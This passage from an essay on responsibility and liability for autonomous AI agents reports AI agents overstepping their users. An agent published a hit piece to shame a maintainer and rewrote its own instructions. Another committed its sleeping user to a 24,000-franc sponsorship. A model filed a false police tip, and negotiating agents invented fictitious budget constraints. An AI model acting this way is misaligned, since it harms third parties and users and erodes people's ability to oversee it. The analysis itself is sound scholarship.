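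The follow-up helps separate these possibilities. Engelmann and colleagues showed some participants a table of what the machine would report at each setting. These participants explored the settings much more than the others, but they cheated just as much. When the researchers instead changed the labels to "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", 30 per cent chose full honesty and 20 per cent chose maximum cheating. Not having to call their choice cheating seems to have mattered more than not knowing what the machine would do.

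The machine also had no purposes of its own and made no real choices. It changed randomly picked rolls until their total reached the target for that setting. So people were willing to cheat through a vague instruction even when the intermediary was hardly an agent. Henry's vague request for money may likewise sound innocent whatever the AI goes on to decide.

In a later study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model. Participants asked both for about the same amount of cheating. If they thought that a freely choosing intermediary would take some of the blame, we might expect them to ask the human for more. In a similar experiment on tax reporting, participants asked the machine for slightly more cheating, telling it to declare 82.9 per cent of their income on average, compared with 85.0 per cent for the human.

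Across the two tasks, human intermediaries carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The language models, which newer ones have since replaced, carried out about 60 to 95 per cent. People who expect that a human intermediary might refuse and that an AI will probably comply were right about these models.

### What the ratings can settle

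Henry's average causal rating was 51, but the ratings varied about as much as if they were spread evenly from 0 to 100. Some participants must have thought that Henry caused the losses and others that he barely did, so the average does not mean that people thought he had half caused them. If participants had agreed that the AI's decision broke the causal chain between Henry and the losses, his average would have been close to zero.

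Carro and Lagnado also asked how likely the losses would have been without each party. When Henry ordered the hacking, participants gave nearly the same answer for him (23) as for the AI (21), yet they rated him 20 points higher for causing the losses. Their causal ratings therefore reflected more than whether the losses depended on his actions. When he asked only for money, they put the chance of losses without him at 41, perhaps because some thought the AI would have hacked the bank anyway. If so, part of the fall in his causal rating reflects that belief rather than a belief that the AI's choice breaks the causal chain.

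These ratings count against Hart and Honoré's principle as a description of everyday judgment, since people who still give an instigator 75 or more do not treat a later free act as a complete barrier. A lawyer could also use them to guess how a jury will react to a user who left an AI unsupervised.

The ratings are much weaker evidence about whether Henry deserves blame. When the researchers divided the AI into a planner and a tool, what Henry did, wanted and knew stayed the same, but his average blame rating fell from 45 to 28. If he deserves the same blame in both stories, at least one of those averages is wrong, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

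## Is an AI subagent that plans and decides a tool or a second agent?

Whether Henry's AI really was a second party to the bank robbery depends on what such a system does and how much control its user keeps. The ratings of Henry and the AI can't settle that question.

Nora's catering firm has bid for a contract to supply a town's schools. Victor, her only rival, has bid less. Nora asks her AI assistant to get Victor to withdraw. The assistant forwards her exact words to a subagent, an AI system that does part of a larger task for another system. Since the assistant adds nothing, we can treat Nora as the subagent's user.

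The subagent breaks the goal into steps, such as finding out what other work Victor has, drafting an offer and sending it. For each step it picks a tool, which may be a web search, Nora's company files or her email account. It then checks the result against the goal and revises the plan, so if Victor doesn't answer, it may write to his business partner. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes the language model, which recommends what to do next, from the software around it, which uses the tools to carry out the recommendation.

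Engineers call the software around a subagent a harness. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that the harness supplies the objective, the checks and the rules for retrying and stopping, and that people still write most of its logic. Some of the subagent's apparent persistence may therefore come from a line of code that makes it try three times. We can say that the subagent "decides" in the thin sense used in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019), where a driverless car decides to stop when a light is about to turn red.

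### The dilemma

Commentators have often described generative AI as a tool whose harm depends on the user, but *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent is an actor in society. This choice creates a dilemma for attribution. If the subagent has no intentions, it is an elaborate tool, and the chain from Nora's instruction to the email that reaches Victor is not heteromesial in Bishop's sense, because no second agent acts within it. If the subagent does have intentions, the chain is heteromesial, and the subagent may be a preemptive intermediary that takes control away from Nora. As with Stringer's words to Omar, the question is how much of what follows Nora's typing is her own action.

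A subagent's complexity alone is weak evidence that it is a second agent. The network that carries an ordinary email splits it into packets, picks a route for each one, checks which have arrived and sends the missing ones again. These are simple forms of planning, checking and revising, yet the person who wrote the email is still the one who sent it. Similarly, a driver who uses a satnav still drives to the coast herself, even though the satnav chooses among thousands of routes and finds a new one when she misses a turning.

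A system's lack of intentions also doesn't show that its user is in control. In Buckareff's example, a surgeon's implant has no intentions of its own but takes control by implementing its designer's. His explanation doesn't cover a subagent whose behaviour comes from training and surprises its designers as much as its user.

An experiment by Shkolnikov shows how a system can develop directed behaviour that nobody designed. A simulated body moved around a virtual dish containing a source of food. A command pushed the body towards the food's estimated location, and a tiny controller added its own push. Controllers near the food lasted longer and so left more mutated copies, but none received a goal or a score. When the food moved and the estimate became outdated, the surviving controllers came to use a local signal from the food. The share of time the body spent near the food rose from about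 3 per cent to between 68 and 86 per cent. Each controller had only twenty parameters, so it can hardly have had intentions, yet it steered the body away from where the command was pushing it.

Having intentions isn't enough to take control either. A postman, like the assistant who holds the wires, acts intentionally but doesn't become the author of the letters he delivers. If any second agent breaks the chain, as Peacocke and Brand hold, we must settle whether the subagent has intentions before attributing anything to Nora. Otherwise, intentions matter mainly because a system that has them may have purposes of its own.

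### Does a language model intend anything?

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists four functional roles of intentions. An intention poses a problem for the agent to solve and screens out incompatible intentions. The agent also tracks whether its attempts are succeeding and distinguishes possible events from actual ones. Nora's subagent seems to do well on solving problems and tracking success, since it breaks the goal into steps and checks the results.

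It is less clear that one of the subagent's plans would stop it from adopting a conflicting one. A person who sincerely offers Victor a friendly deal would normally stop looking for ways to ruin him. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea (2026) argues that designers of AI agents must give them capacities for consistency and unity of purpose, a requirement he thinks most accounts of AI agency have overlooked. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that irrelevant features of a prompt may change how language models behave.

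Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for goals inside a language model. They took three criteria from the philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory: an agent commits to a goal before acting, can reach it by different means, and keeps it until the work is done. They gave a coding model lists of two to four small programming jobs, such as checking whether any words in a list are palindromes. They found that the combined output of 122 of the model's attention heads, components that draw information from earlier text, represented the next job.

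The researchers could get a correct description of the next job from this output in over 90 per cent of cases, three tokens (fragments of text) before the model began the job. When they copied the output into a run in another programming language, the model usually did the same job there, with different code. The output also stayed recognizably similar while the model worked. So the model seems to contain a state that represents what it is about to do and helps to cause it, which is much of what the causal theory of action requires.

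But the model does not maintain this state, because its design prevents it from passing a state forward over many tokens. It appears to reread the goal from the prompt and compare it with the work so far. When the researchers changed what a wider set of heads read in the list of jobs, the model switched to the substituted job about 94 per cent of the time. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the state counts as a goal on theories that care about what it represents, but not on theories that require an agent to maintain a single state throughout. They add that models of this size don't reliably persist through obstacles.

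If Nora's subagent keeps returning to her instruction for its goal, her words continue to control it, much as the patient's signals control his arm through the wires. But the experiment specified the jobs in the prompt, whereas Nora's subagent has to write its own steps, so the text it reads soon includes its own plans and whatever it has found on the web.

Philosophers disagree about whether such states amount to intentions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models have mental representations on several philosophical theories, though they call the data "not decisive". Iwan Williams compared two kinds of representation in language models with five properties of intentions. The abstract on his PhilPeople page reports many similarities to human intentions and some important differences.

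On the other side, Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that probabilistic mappings from input to output fully characterize what a language model does, and that its apparent intentionality is only derived. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the forms of agency we sometimes attribute to them. It points out that a system's words could refer to things in the world even if the system didn't mean anything by them.

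The argument from probabilities is weak, because a complete description of Nora's neurons would not show that she lacks intentions. Keshet's requirement that a responsible agent own its acts as commitments is more persuasive. It is hard to see what a subagent has committed itself to if changing one line of its prompt would change its goal. But this requirement concerns moral responsibility, and a system could fail it and still have states that select and guide what it does. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces these disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so further experiments may not settle them.

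### Five tests from the human cases

We can judge most of Nora's case without settling that dispute. The human cases suggest five tests that apply equally to a broker, a dog or a computer program:

- Who set the goal? Trotsky's murder was Stalin's project, whereas assassin B had his own mission before A fired.
- Who chose the means? A client whose manager picks the shares has not intentionally bought those particular shares.
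- Does any purpose besides the user's guide the intermediary? The surgeon's implant serves the surgeon even when it carries out what the patient wants.
- Can the user correct the intermediary in time? A patient can redirect his arm through the assistant's wires, but not once a neurophysiologist has taken over the movement.
- Could the user foresee what the intermediary would choose? Stringer knew Omar well enough to expect the killing.

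The five tests matter for different kinds of attribution. The goal, the means and any separate purpose matter most for whether the user did something. Foresight matters for whether the user is morally responsible, but not for whether the user caused the result. The ability to correct the intermediary matters for both doing and responsibility, since a user who can steer it has more control over the outcome and less excuse for it. A user can cause a result without meeting any of the five tests, because the result may depend on the user's instruction even if the user neither chose the means nor expected them.

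It is especially hard to tell whether an AI has a purpose besides the user's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that we can reasonably guess an animal's drives, such as feeding and fleeing, but are much less certain which drives, if any, a language model has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

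Even if Nora's subagent has no intentions, it could still acquire a second purpose in at least two ways. Its maker might have programmed it to favour the maker's business partners. Or training might have rewarded it for completing jobs, so that it keeps going when Nora would rather it gave up.

### Five levels of user involvement

Designers can change how large a role the user has in choosing the means and correcting the work without changing what the system can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an AI agent to operate without user involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role. It illustrates them by following one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI, through all five levels with the same model and tools. The table does the same with Nora's request.

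| Level and user's role | What the user can do | What Nora's subagent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Suggests phrases while Nora writes to Victor |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Researches Victor's firm while Nora drafts an offer |
| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and asks for changes, but may be unable to take over | Plans the approach and asks Nora what she could offer |
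| 4. Approver | Approves consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck | Writes an email and waits for Nora's approval |
| 5. Observer | Watches the activity log and can only switch the agent off | Writes to Victor without asking Nora |

The levels indicate who chose the means, because planning passes from the user to the agent as the level rises. They also indicate whether the user can correct the agent. The goal stays with the user at every level, since Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. The levels don't measure how well the user can foresee what the agent will do. An agent that only does arithmetic could run unwatched at level 5 without surprising anyone, while an agent with web access might often surprise its user at level 2. The levels also don't show whether the agent has a purpose besides the user's, although Feng and colleagues ask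 how misaligned agents might take advantage of users who have stopped paying attention.

The framework also makes the dilemma look less important. If Nora's subagent moves from level 5 to level 1, its language model can stay the same, along with any intentions it had, but Nora now plans the approach and writes to Victor herself. Whether a message is her doing can therefore depend on the controls she has as well as on what kind of thing the subagent is.

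Approval at level 4 may give Nora less control than it seems to. The subagent makes the proposals and she allows or blocks them, like the neurophysiologist who vetoes some of the patient's requests. Feng and colleagues worry that approval will become "meaningless rubber stamping". Suppose Nora approves forty messages without reading them, and one reveals a secret about Victor. She has sent that message, just as someone who signs a letter without reading it has still signed it, but she has not intentionally revealed the secret.

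The off-switch at level 5 gives her even less control, because an email can reach Victor before she notices it in the log. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, argues for prohibiting weapons that leave humans out of the loop, but allows that some weapons may be acceptable under restrictive conditions if a human "on the loop" supervises them and can intervene. Similarly, this supervision gives little control if the human has no time to act.

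### Four ways to make Victor withdraw

Suppose Victor withdraws because of something the subagent sends. Withdrawing is his act, so the question is whether Nora did the thing that led him to withdraw. In the first version, she gives the subagent a finished email offering Victor a share of the work. In the second, she tells it what to offer and lets it choose the wording.

In the third version, Nora writes only "get Victor to withdraw". The subagent finds a letter in her files showing that Victor was once treated for alcoholism and forwards it to the council. In the fourth version, she gives the same instruction, but the subagent's maker has programmed it to recruit businesses for the maker's trading site. The subagent offers Victor a free listing there if he gives up local tenders.

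| What the subagent does | Did Nora do it? | Did she cause the withdrawal? | Is she morally responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends her own text | Yes, she made the offer | Yes | Yes, for the offer and its result |
| Chooses the wording | Yes, she made the offer, but she didn't intentionally use those words | Yes | Yes for the offer; for an offensive phrase, only if she should have expected it |
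| Chooses to reveal the secret | No, though she set the subagent to work | Yes | Yes for the withdrawal; for the disclosure, it depends on what she foresaw or should have foreseen |
| Pursues its maker's aim | No | Only if the subagent would not have approached Victor anyway | Not for this offer, unless she had reason to suspect the program |

When the subagent sends Nora's own text, the outcome is attributable to her under all five tests. When it chooses the wording, it resembles the investment manager who chooses which shares to buy. If the subagent writes that Victor's kitchen is filthy, Nora has still made him an offer, but she hasn't intentionally insulted him.

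When the subagent reveals the secret, it again chooses a message that will lead Victor to withdraw, and its internal states may be of exactly the same kind. This time, though, Nora has told it nothing about the means. The instruction "get Victor to withdraw" is too general to be convincing as authorization for a disclosure, even if we read it as permitting any means and so making the disclosure hers by proxy. By Garcia-Godinez's argument, she also couldn't authorize a disclosure that she had no right to make.

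Her moral responsibility for the disclosure can vary, even though the subagent made it. If she knew about the letter, expected the subagent to use it and hoped that it would, she is fully to blame by Blomberg's principle. If she gave the subagent all her files and told it to do whatever worked, without thinking about the letter, she was at least careless. If she restricted the subagent to public information and the restriction failed in a way she couldn't have expected, she bears little blame.

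The offer of a free listing gives Nora the result she wanted, just as assassin B gave A the death he wanted, but in each case the act was done for another purpose. This is the clearest break between Nora's instruction and the act. It requires no planning or intentions in the subagent, because a simple rule in the program could have produced the same offer.

### Agent enough to act, but not to bear blame

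It is natural to say that the subagent, not Nora, revealed Victor's secret, but it would be pointless to resent the subagent or expect it to feel guilty. Himmelreich calls such systems merely minimal agents, which can form beliefs, decide and act but cannot be responsible for their actions. He assumes that autonomous weapons will be minimal agents and counts animals as minimal agents too. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes a similar category between tools and full moral agents, with fuzzy boundaries at both ends, and uses child soldiers as his human example.

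This middle position is coherent because bearing blame requires more than breaking the link between the user and an act. The subagent can break that link by selecting means that Nora's instruction didn't settle. According to Sparrow, a machine would also have to be open to punishment to be responsible, so it would have to be able to suffer in a way that we find morally compelling. Stopping a robot's wages would not be enough. Other philosophers would ask instead whether the subagent could understand why exposing Victor was wrong. It could fail either requirement and still have chosen the letter, in the thin sense of "chosen".

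Forwarding the letter helped get Victor to withdraw, so the disclosure differs from a malfunction like a failed brake, which doesn't help the driver get where he is going. Someone who denies that the subagent acts at all might still call it a malfunction, but the process that picked the letter was the same one that would have picked a polite offer. If choosing an offer counts as successful planning, choosing the letter can't be a mere breakdown.

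Criminal law's innocent-agent doctrine fits this case poorly. Courts attributed the child's act to Catherine Michael because she wanted the baby dead, but Nora didn't want to expose Victor. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* suggests that legal doctrines about directing other people's actions could help settle responsibility for robots. But the innocent-agent doctrine helps most when the user intended the harm, and responsibility was already least in doubt in those cases.

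An adult innocent agent like Michael's nurse is blameless because she didn't know what was in the bottle. If someone had told her, she could have been to blame for giving the laudanum. The subagent may already have processed a line marking Victor's letter as confidential, but giving it more information doesn't make it something we can blame.

Like an AI subagent that plans and decides, a trained animal makes some choices of its own. When a handler sends a police dog after a suspect, the dog chooses its path and where to bite. We say that the handler set the dog on the suspect, but not that the handler bit the suspect. Of the two, only the handler can be to blame. If the dog attacks a bystander instead, the handler's blame depends partly on what he knew about the dog.

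But a handler knows roughly what drives a dog, and a dog has few means to choose from. Nora's subagent can search thousands of files and use means she has never considered, and she knows less about what guides its choice. Not knowing doesn't excuse her much if she could have limited its options, for example by keeping it out of her files.

### The responsibility gap

If the subagent can't bear blame and Nora took reasonable care, it may seem that nobody is responsible for the disclosure. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and much of the debate about it concerns weapons. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error.

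Sparrow then considers who could be responsible. He argues that the designers are not responsible if they warned the army of the risk, or if the machine has enough autonomy to make choices they could neither control nor predict. The officer who sent the machine is not responsible if it really chose its own target, and the machine cannot be responsible because it cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow thinks that fighting a just war requires someone who can be responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical.

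His argument assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, we cannot hold anyone else responsible for what it does. If Blomberg is right that Stringer is to blame, Testimony is a counterexample, since Omar acts autonomously. The assumption is more plausible for an officer who wanted only legitimate attacks, or for Nora if she never meant to expose Victor. The hard cases are therefore those where the user did not intend what the intermediary did.

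Himmelreich grants, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control, but he argues that commanders have it. On his definition, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order he can give such that:

- if he gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if he did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

A commander who orders a weapon to bomb a particular compound usually meets this definition of control. If he instead orders it to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets, he doesn't control whether it bombs one particular target, because in similar situations it would have bombed another target or none. But Himmelreich argues that the commander does control a "probabilistic outcome", which is that the weapon goes out and bombs some target or none.

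Nora's position is similar. Suppose that in ten relevantly similar situations, the subagent would offer Victor money six times, appeal to his conscience three times and reveal his secret once. Although Nora doesn't control whether it reveals the secret, she does control whether to take a one in ten risk that it will.

Himmelreich supports his view with the case of a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but he is obviously responsible. Because the killer means harm, Himmelreich adds a case in which no one does. A mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The commander has to answer for taking the risk, even if it was reasonable and he deserves no blame.

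Controlling the probabilistic outcome amounts to controlling the launch, because once launched, the weapon must bomb either some target or none. Himmelreich accepts that this makes the commander responsible for taking a risk, but not for the bombing itself. He defines a responsibility gap as a case in which nobody is responsible for what a minimal agent does, but a human who did the same thing would be. By that definition, the bombing still seems to leave a gap.

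He could reply that the commander may still be responsible for the bombing, even if that responsibility rests on his control over the risk. Either way, the commander has to justify his order and perhaps apologize. Blomberg's approach offers another solution, because it allows people to be responsible for results they do not fully control. This helps in Nora's case only if she foresaw the disclosure or should have.

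Himmelreich thinks commanders can easily foresee that a weapon might make mistakes, and he expects armed forces to test their weapons and tell commanders how often the weapons fail. But knowing that something might go wrong isn't enough for blame, since anyone who hires a plumber knows that much. To be blamed, Nora would need some reason to expect harm of roughly this kind, such as the misuse of private files. Himmelreich claims to have shown only that lack of control does not excuse commanders, not that they are to blame.

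A careful user may therefore be answerable for a harm that is nobody's fault. Himmelreich doubts that such gaps are troubling in themselves, partly because his definition implies that animals create them too. When a gentle dog with no history of biting hurts a visitor, its owner may apologize and pay the doctor's bill without anyone looking for someone to blame. Sparrow could answer that the owner, unlike someone who deploys an autonomous weapon, did not send the dog out to choose whom to kill.

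## Who answers when an AI agent chooses means its user never chose?

Nora's subagent is imaginary, but in 2026 real AI agents also did things that nobody seems to have asked for. One publicly attacked a programmer, another promised money that its user could not pay, and a third sent a false tip to the police. Courts and legislators have to decide who is liable for such acts even while philosophers disagree about whether the agents intended them.

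### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then published an attack on him of about 1,100 words, which he sees as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. His account on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, includes a statement from the agent's anonymous operator.

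The operator ran the agent on OpenClaw, a program that keeps an AI agent working on a schedule, and told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent also had instructions to blog about its work. When it reported that someone had commented on a change, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they didn't order the attack or read it before it went online.

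The agent's configuration file, known as its "soul", described it as a "scientific programming God". It included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down, to champion free speech and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since getting an AI to behave badly usually takes elaborate tricks. The operator could hardly have predicted this particular post, but could have expected an agent with that character, a public blog and no editor to publish something offensive eventually.

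The agent could edit the file, and the operator does not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down were added or changed. If the operator wrote them, the operator made the agent combative. If the agent wrote them, it could do so because the operator had let it rewrite its own instructions. The file required the agent to tell its user about any change, so the operator may have been warned.

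Requiring approval for each blog post would have given the operator a chance to stop the attack. Once people began to complain, the operator told the agent only "you should act more professional" and left it running for six days after the post appeared. Leaving it running cannot have caused the post, which was already online, but it gave the agent time to do more harm.

The agent later disputed that its operator was responsible. In a comment that The Shamblog reproduces, it pointed out that the operator had given it guidance only after the attack, and asked what an operator can do to an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. The operator could have switched the agent off. The lack of earlier guidance also seems to count against the operator, since nobody else was supervising the agent.

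The operator's story may be false. Shambaugh found that the agent had been active on GitHub, a site for sharing code, for 59 hours without a long break, and had published the attack eight hours in. This suggests that no human was doing the work, but the operator could still have sent an order. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75 per cent, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5 per cent.

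### A promise in Davos and a tip in Philadelphia

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts the second incident from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

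The sponsorship was a way to get Heyneman access to Davos, so unlike the attack on Shambaugh, it clearly served the goal the user had set. Heyneman might have foreseen that someone would ask for money, but he could not step in while he was asleep. To protect him, the agent would have needed a rule against agreeing to terms without asking him. A spending limit on his bank card would not have been enough, because the agent caused the trouble by making a promise.

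The third incident involved an AI company's own use of its model. In October 2026 Anthropic published "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", a report on things its Claude models had done on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which it could have done beforehand. Because Anthropic had both built the model and used it, it could not blame a customer or another developer.

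### What California's law rules out

Since January 2026, California has had a statute, known by its bill number, AB 316, on the defense that the AI did it. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* gives the text, which has three clauses.

Clause (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. The definition does not mention intentions, so a court can apply the law without deciding whether an agent has any.

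Under clause (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The clause covers users like Rathbun's operator as well as companies that build AI systems.

Under clause (c), the defendant can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of another person or entity.

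Suppose Victor sues Nora in California because her subagent revealed his treatment for alcoholism. Nora cannot defend herself by saying that the subagent chose to reveal it. But Victor still has to prove his case, and Nora can argue that she had restricted the subagent to public information and had no reason to expect the restriction to fail. She can also blame the company that sold her the faulty restriction, or argue that Victor would have lost the same business anyway.

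The barred argument can rest on the same facts as some of the permitted ones. Rathbun's operator could still tell a court that they did not order or read the attack, as evidence that they could not have foreseen it. Shambaugh could reply by pointing to the soul file and the instruction not to ask. If the agent's autonomy were a defence in itself, this reply would fail, because what the operator should have expected would not matter.

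Under the autonomy doctrine in criminal law, Omar's free and informed choice breaks the chain of causation even though Stringer foresaw it. AB 316 does not let an AI's choice have that effect in a California civil case. But the statute only limits what a defendant may argue, and does not settle whether an AI can act autonomously or whether its actions count as its user's.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) analyses an earlier version of the bill, which had no equivalent of clause (c). TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even when it bore on causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The committee answered that defendants could still present relevant evidence. The final text explicitly protects all three kinds of evidence.

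The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the defence that the bill would ban. It cited a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) note in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that the decision does not bind American courts, and stress that AB 316 does not create strict liability.

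The right to blame other people or entities affects how much a victim recovers. Suppose a court values Shambaugh's harm at $100,000, and each party pays only for its own share of the fault. If the court could assign half the fault to the agent, Shambaugh would recover only $50,000, because the agent owns nothing. If the court instead assigned 70 per cent to the operator and 30 per cent to a software company, he would recover the full amount. A defendant might try Air Canada's argument and call the agent an "entity", but a court would probably see this as the barred defence under another name.

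### How precisely must someone foresee the harm?

Since AB 316 keeps foreseeability as an issue, a defendant can still argue that the agent was too unpredictable for anyone to foresee the harm. Whether this works depends on how specifically we describe the harm. Hardly anyone could foresee that an agent would publish this particular attack on this maintainer, but it is much easier to foresee that an agent told not to stand down will publish something damaging about a person who gets in its way.

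*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu 2026) examines this problem in American negligence law. A plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury closely enough connected to the risk. Foreseeability can matter at each of these stages. Judges decide whether there was a duty, while juries usually decide whether the defendant breached it and whether the injury was closely enough connected to the risk.

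In one of Abungu's examples, a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operations. The agent wrongly gives a critical heart patient a low priority, and the patient dies. In some states, the family would have to show at the duty stage that the developer could have foreseen this kind of scheduling error. The developer could answer that the error came from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. A judge who accepted this might dismiss the case before a jury heard it.

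Abungu wants judges to use a broader description at this stage and treat any personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people want from it) as foreseeable to its developer. The family would then pass the duty stage, but would still have to show that the developer was careless and that the death was close enough to the risks the developer had created, so a developer that had tested the agent thoroughly could still win.

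Abungu's reason is that developers choose to build unpredictable systems. They could use simpler models that people can inspect, but they usually prefer the better performance of complex ones. They also choose to let a system find its own way to a goal. Abungu argues that it would be unfair if they could then escape liability because nobody knew what the system would do.

One objection is that this unpredictability comes from the technology and not from anyone's choice. Abungu replies that using the technology was itself a choice. This is partly persuasive, but for many tasks a simpler model would not work, so the alternative would be to offer no product. In those cases, the argument is a better reason to make developers pay for some of the harm their products do than to call them careless.

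The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object that liability for unforeseeable harm does not make people more careful, because nobody can take precautions against something they can't foresee. Abungu answers that such liability might still push developers towards more transparent systems, and that helping injured people get compensation is also worthwhile. Developers can limit what an agent is able to do even if they can't predict its next mistake.

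Abungu writes only about developers and personal injury, so applying the proposal to Rathbun's operator means extending it. The operator did not design the underlying models, and Shambaugh's injury was to his reputation. But the operator chose to give up control, and tort law generally protects reputation more strongly than purely financial interests. If a court accepted that extension, the operator would owe Shambaugh a duty of care, and a jury would decide whether leaving the blog unsupervised was careless.

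But the description can't be too general, because knowing only that something might go wrong is not enough for blame. Abungu avoids this problem by using the broad description only to decide whether there was a duty and leaving the details to the jury.

### Hands-off users

Yao asks how the user and the agent were working together when the harmful step took place. In *pure tool use*, the user controls each step, and ordinary product liability law applies. In *collaborative planning*, they divide the planning. Either the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, as in Davos, or the agent gives advice and the user acts on it. In *autonomous drift*, the agent does something that fits no plan we could fairly attribute to the user.

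To classify a step, a court would look at the log of what the user and the agent did and ask four questions:

- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Did the step fall within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one affecting other people, without asking for confirmation?

When the chain is intact but the user never authorized the means, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. A homeowner who hires a roofer is generally not liable for the roofer's careless methods, because the roofer decides how to do the work. By this reasoning, Heyneman should not automatically bear the cost of the sponsorship. If the agent could make such promises without asking for confirmation, the developer or whoever else made it available may be liable instead. Heyneman would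 share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent full authority to make contracts.

When an agent drifts, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons the job to pursue their own purpose, which lawyers call a frolic. An employer is not liable for what an employee does on a frolic, so the user is no longer liable for the agent's conduct. The developer is strictly liable for making an agent that could drift without checking back.

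Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about a user who leaves the planning to the agent. They call AI systems phantom agents because such systems pursue goals and affect people's rights but cannot be legally responsible themselves. They argue that in contract and tort "greater autonomy typically shifts risk toward the principal", so someone who gives an agent a broad task should answer for more because they have authorized more. They model this on the liability of employers, who are liable for what employees do in the course of their work even if the employer did nothing wrong.

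Their argument is strongest for contracts. American statutes allow software to form a contract that no human has reviewed, and 49 states have adopted one such law, according to the Substack newsletter profhoffman. If Heyneman's agent appeared to have his permission to negotiate, the businessman could argue that he reasonably relied on its promise. Heyneman could answer that a request for meetings did not authorize a five-figure sponsorship. Swiss law might govern the deal instead of American law.

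Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments to see how much AI agents depart from their instructions. In the first, agents worked on a software task while the researchers introduced failures. The agents often changed their methods, but in 50 trials none replaced the goal, even when they gave up. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The agents invented budget limits and cost pressures that were not in their instructions.

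These results suggest that users should expect a blocked agent to look for another way to its goal, and that it may deceive people in the process. They also suggest that Davos is a more typical case than true drift. But 50 trials on one kind of task is a small sample. If agents replaced their goal in one run out of 20, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance of seeing no such case in 50 runs. The trials also did not test agents that can rewrite their own instructions over many days, as Rathbun could.

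For criminal cases, Gervais and Nay focus on the decision to deploy the agent. They would not treat the AI as having a guilty mind, but they think someone who releases it into a risky setting while aware of the danger may be reckless. As evidence about agents accumulates, people have a harder time claiming they did not know the risk.

They also propose five factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional. As Lee and colleagues summarize them, these are how far the system went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether it encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it was used. Rathbun scores highly on the first factor. Even if a court treated the attack as intentional, it would still have to decide whether the operator or a software company should pay.

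### What a human agent would have to do

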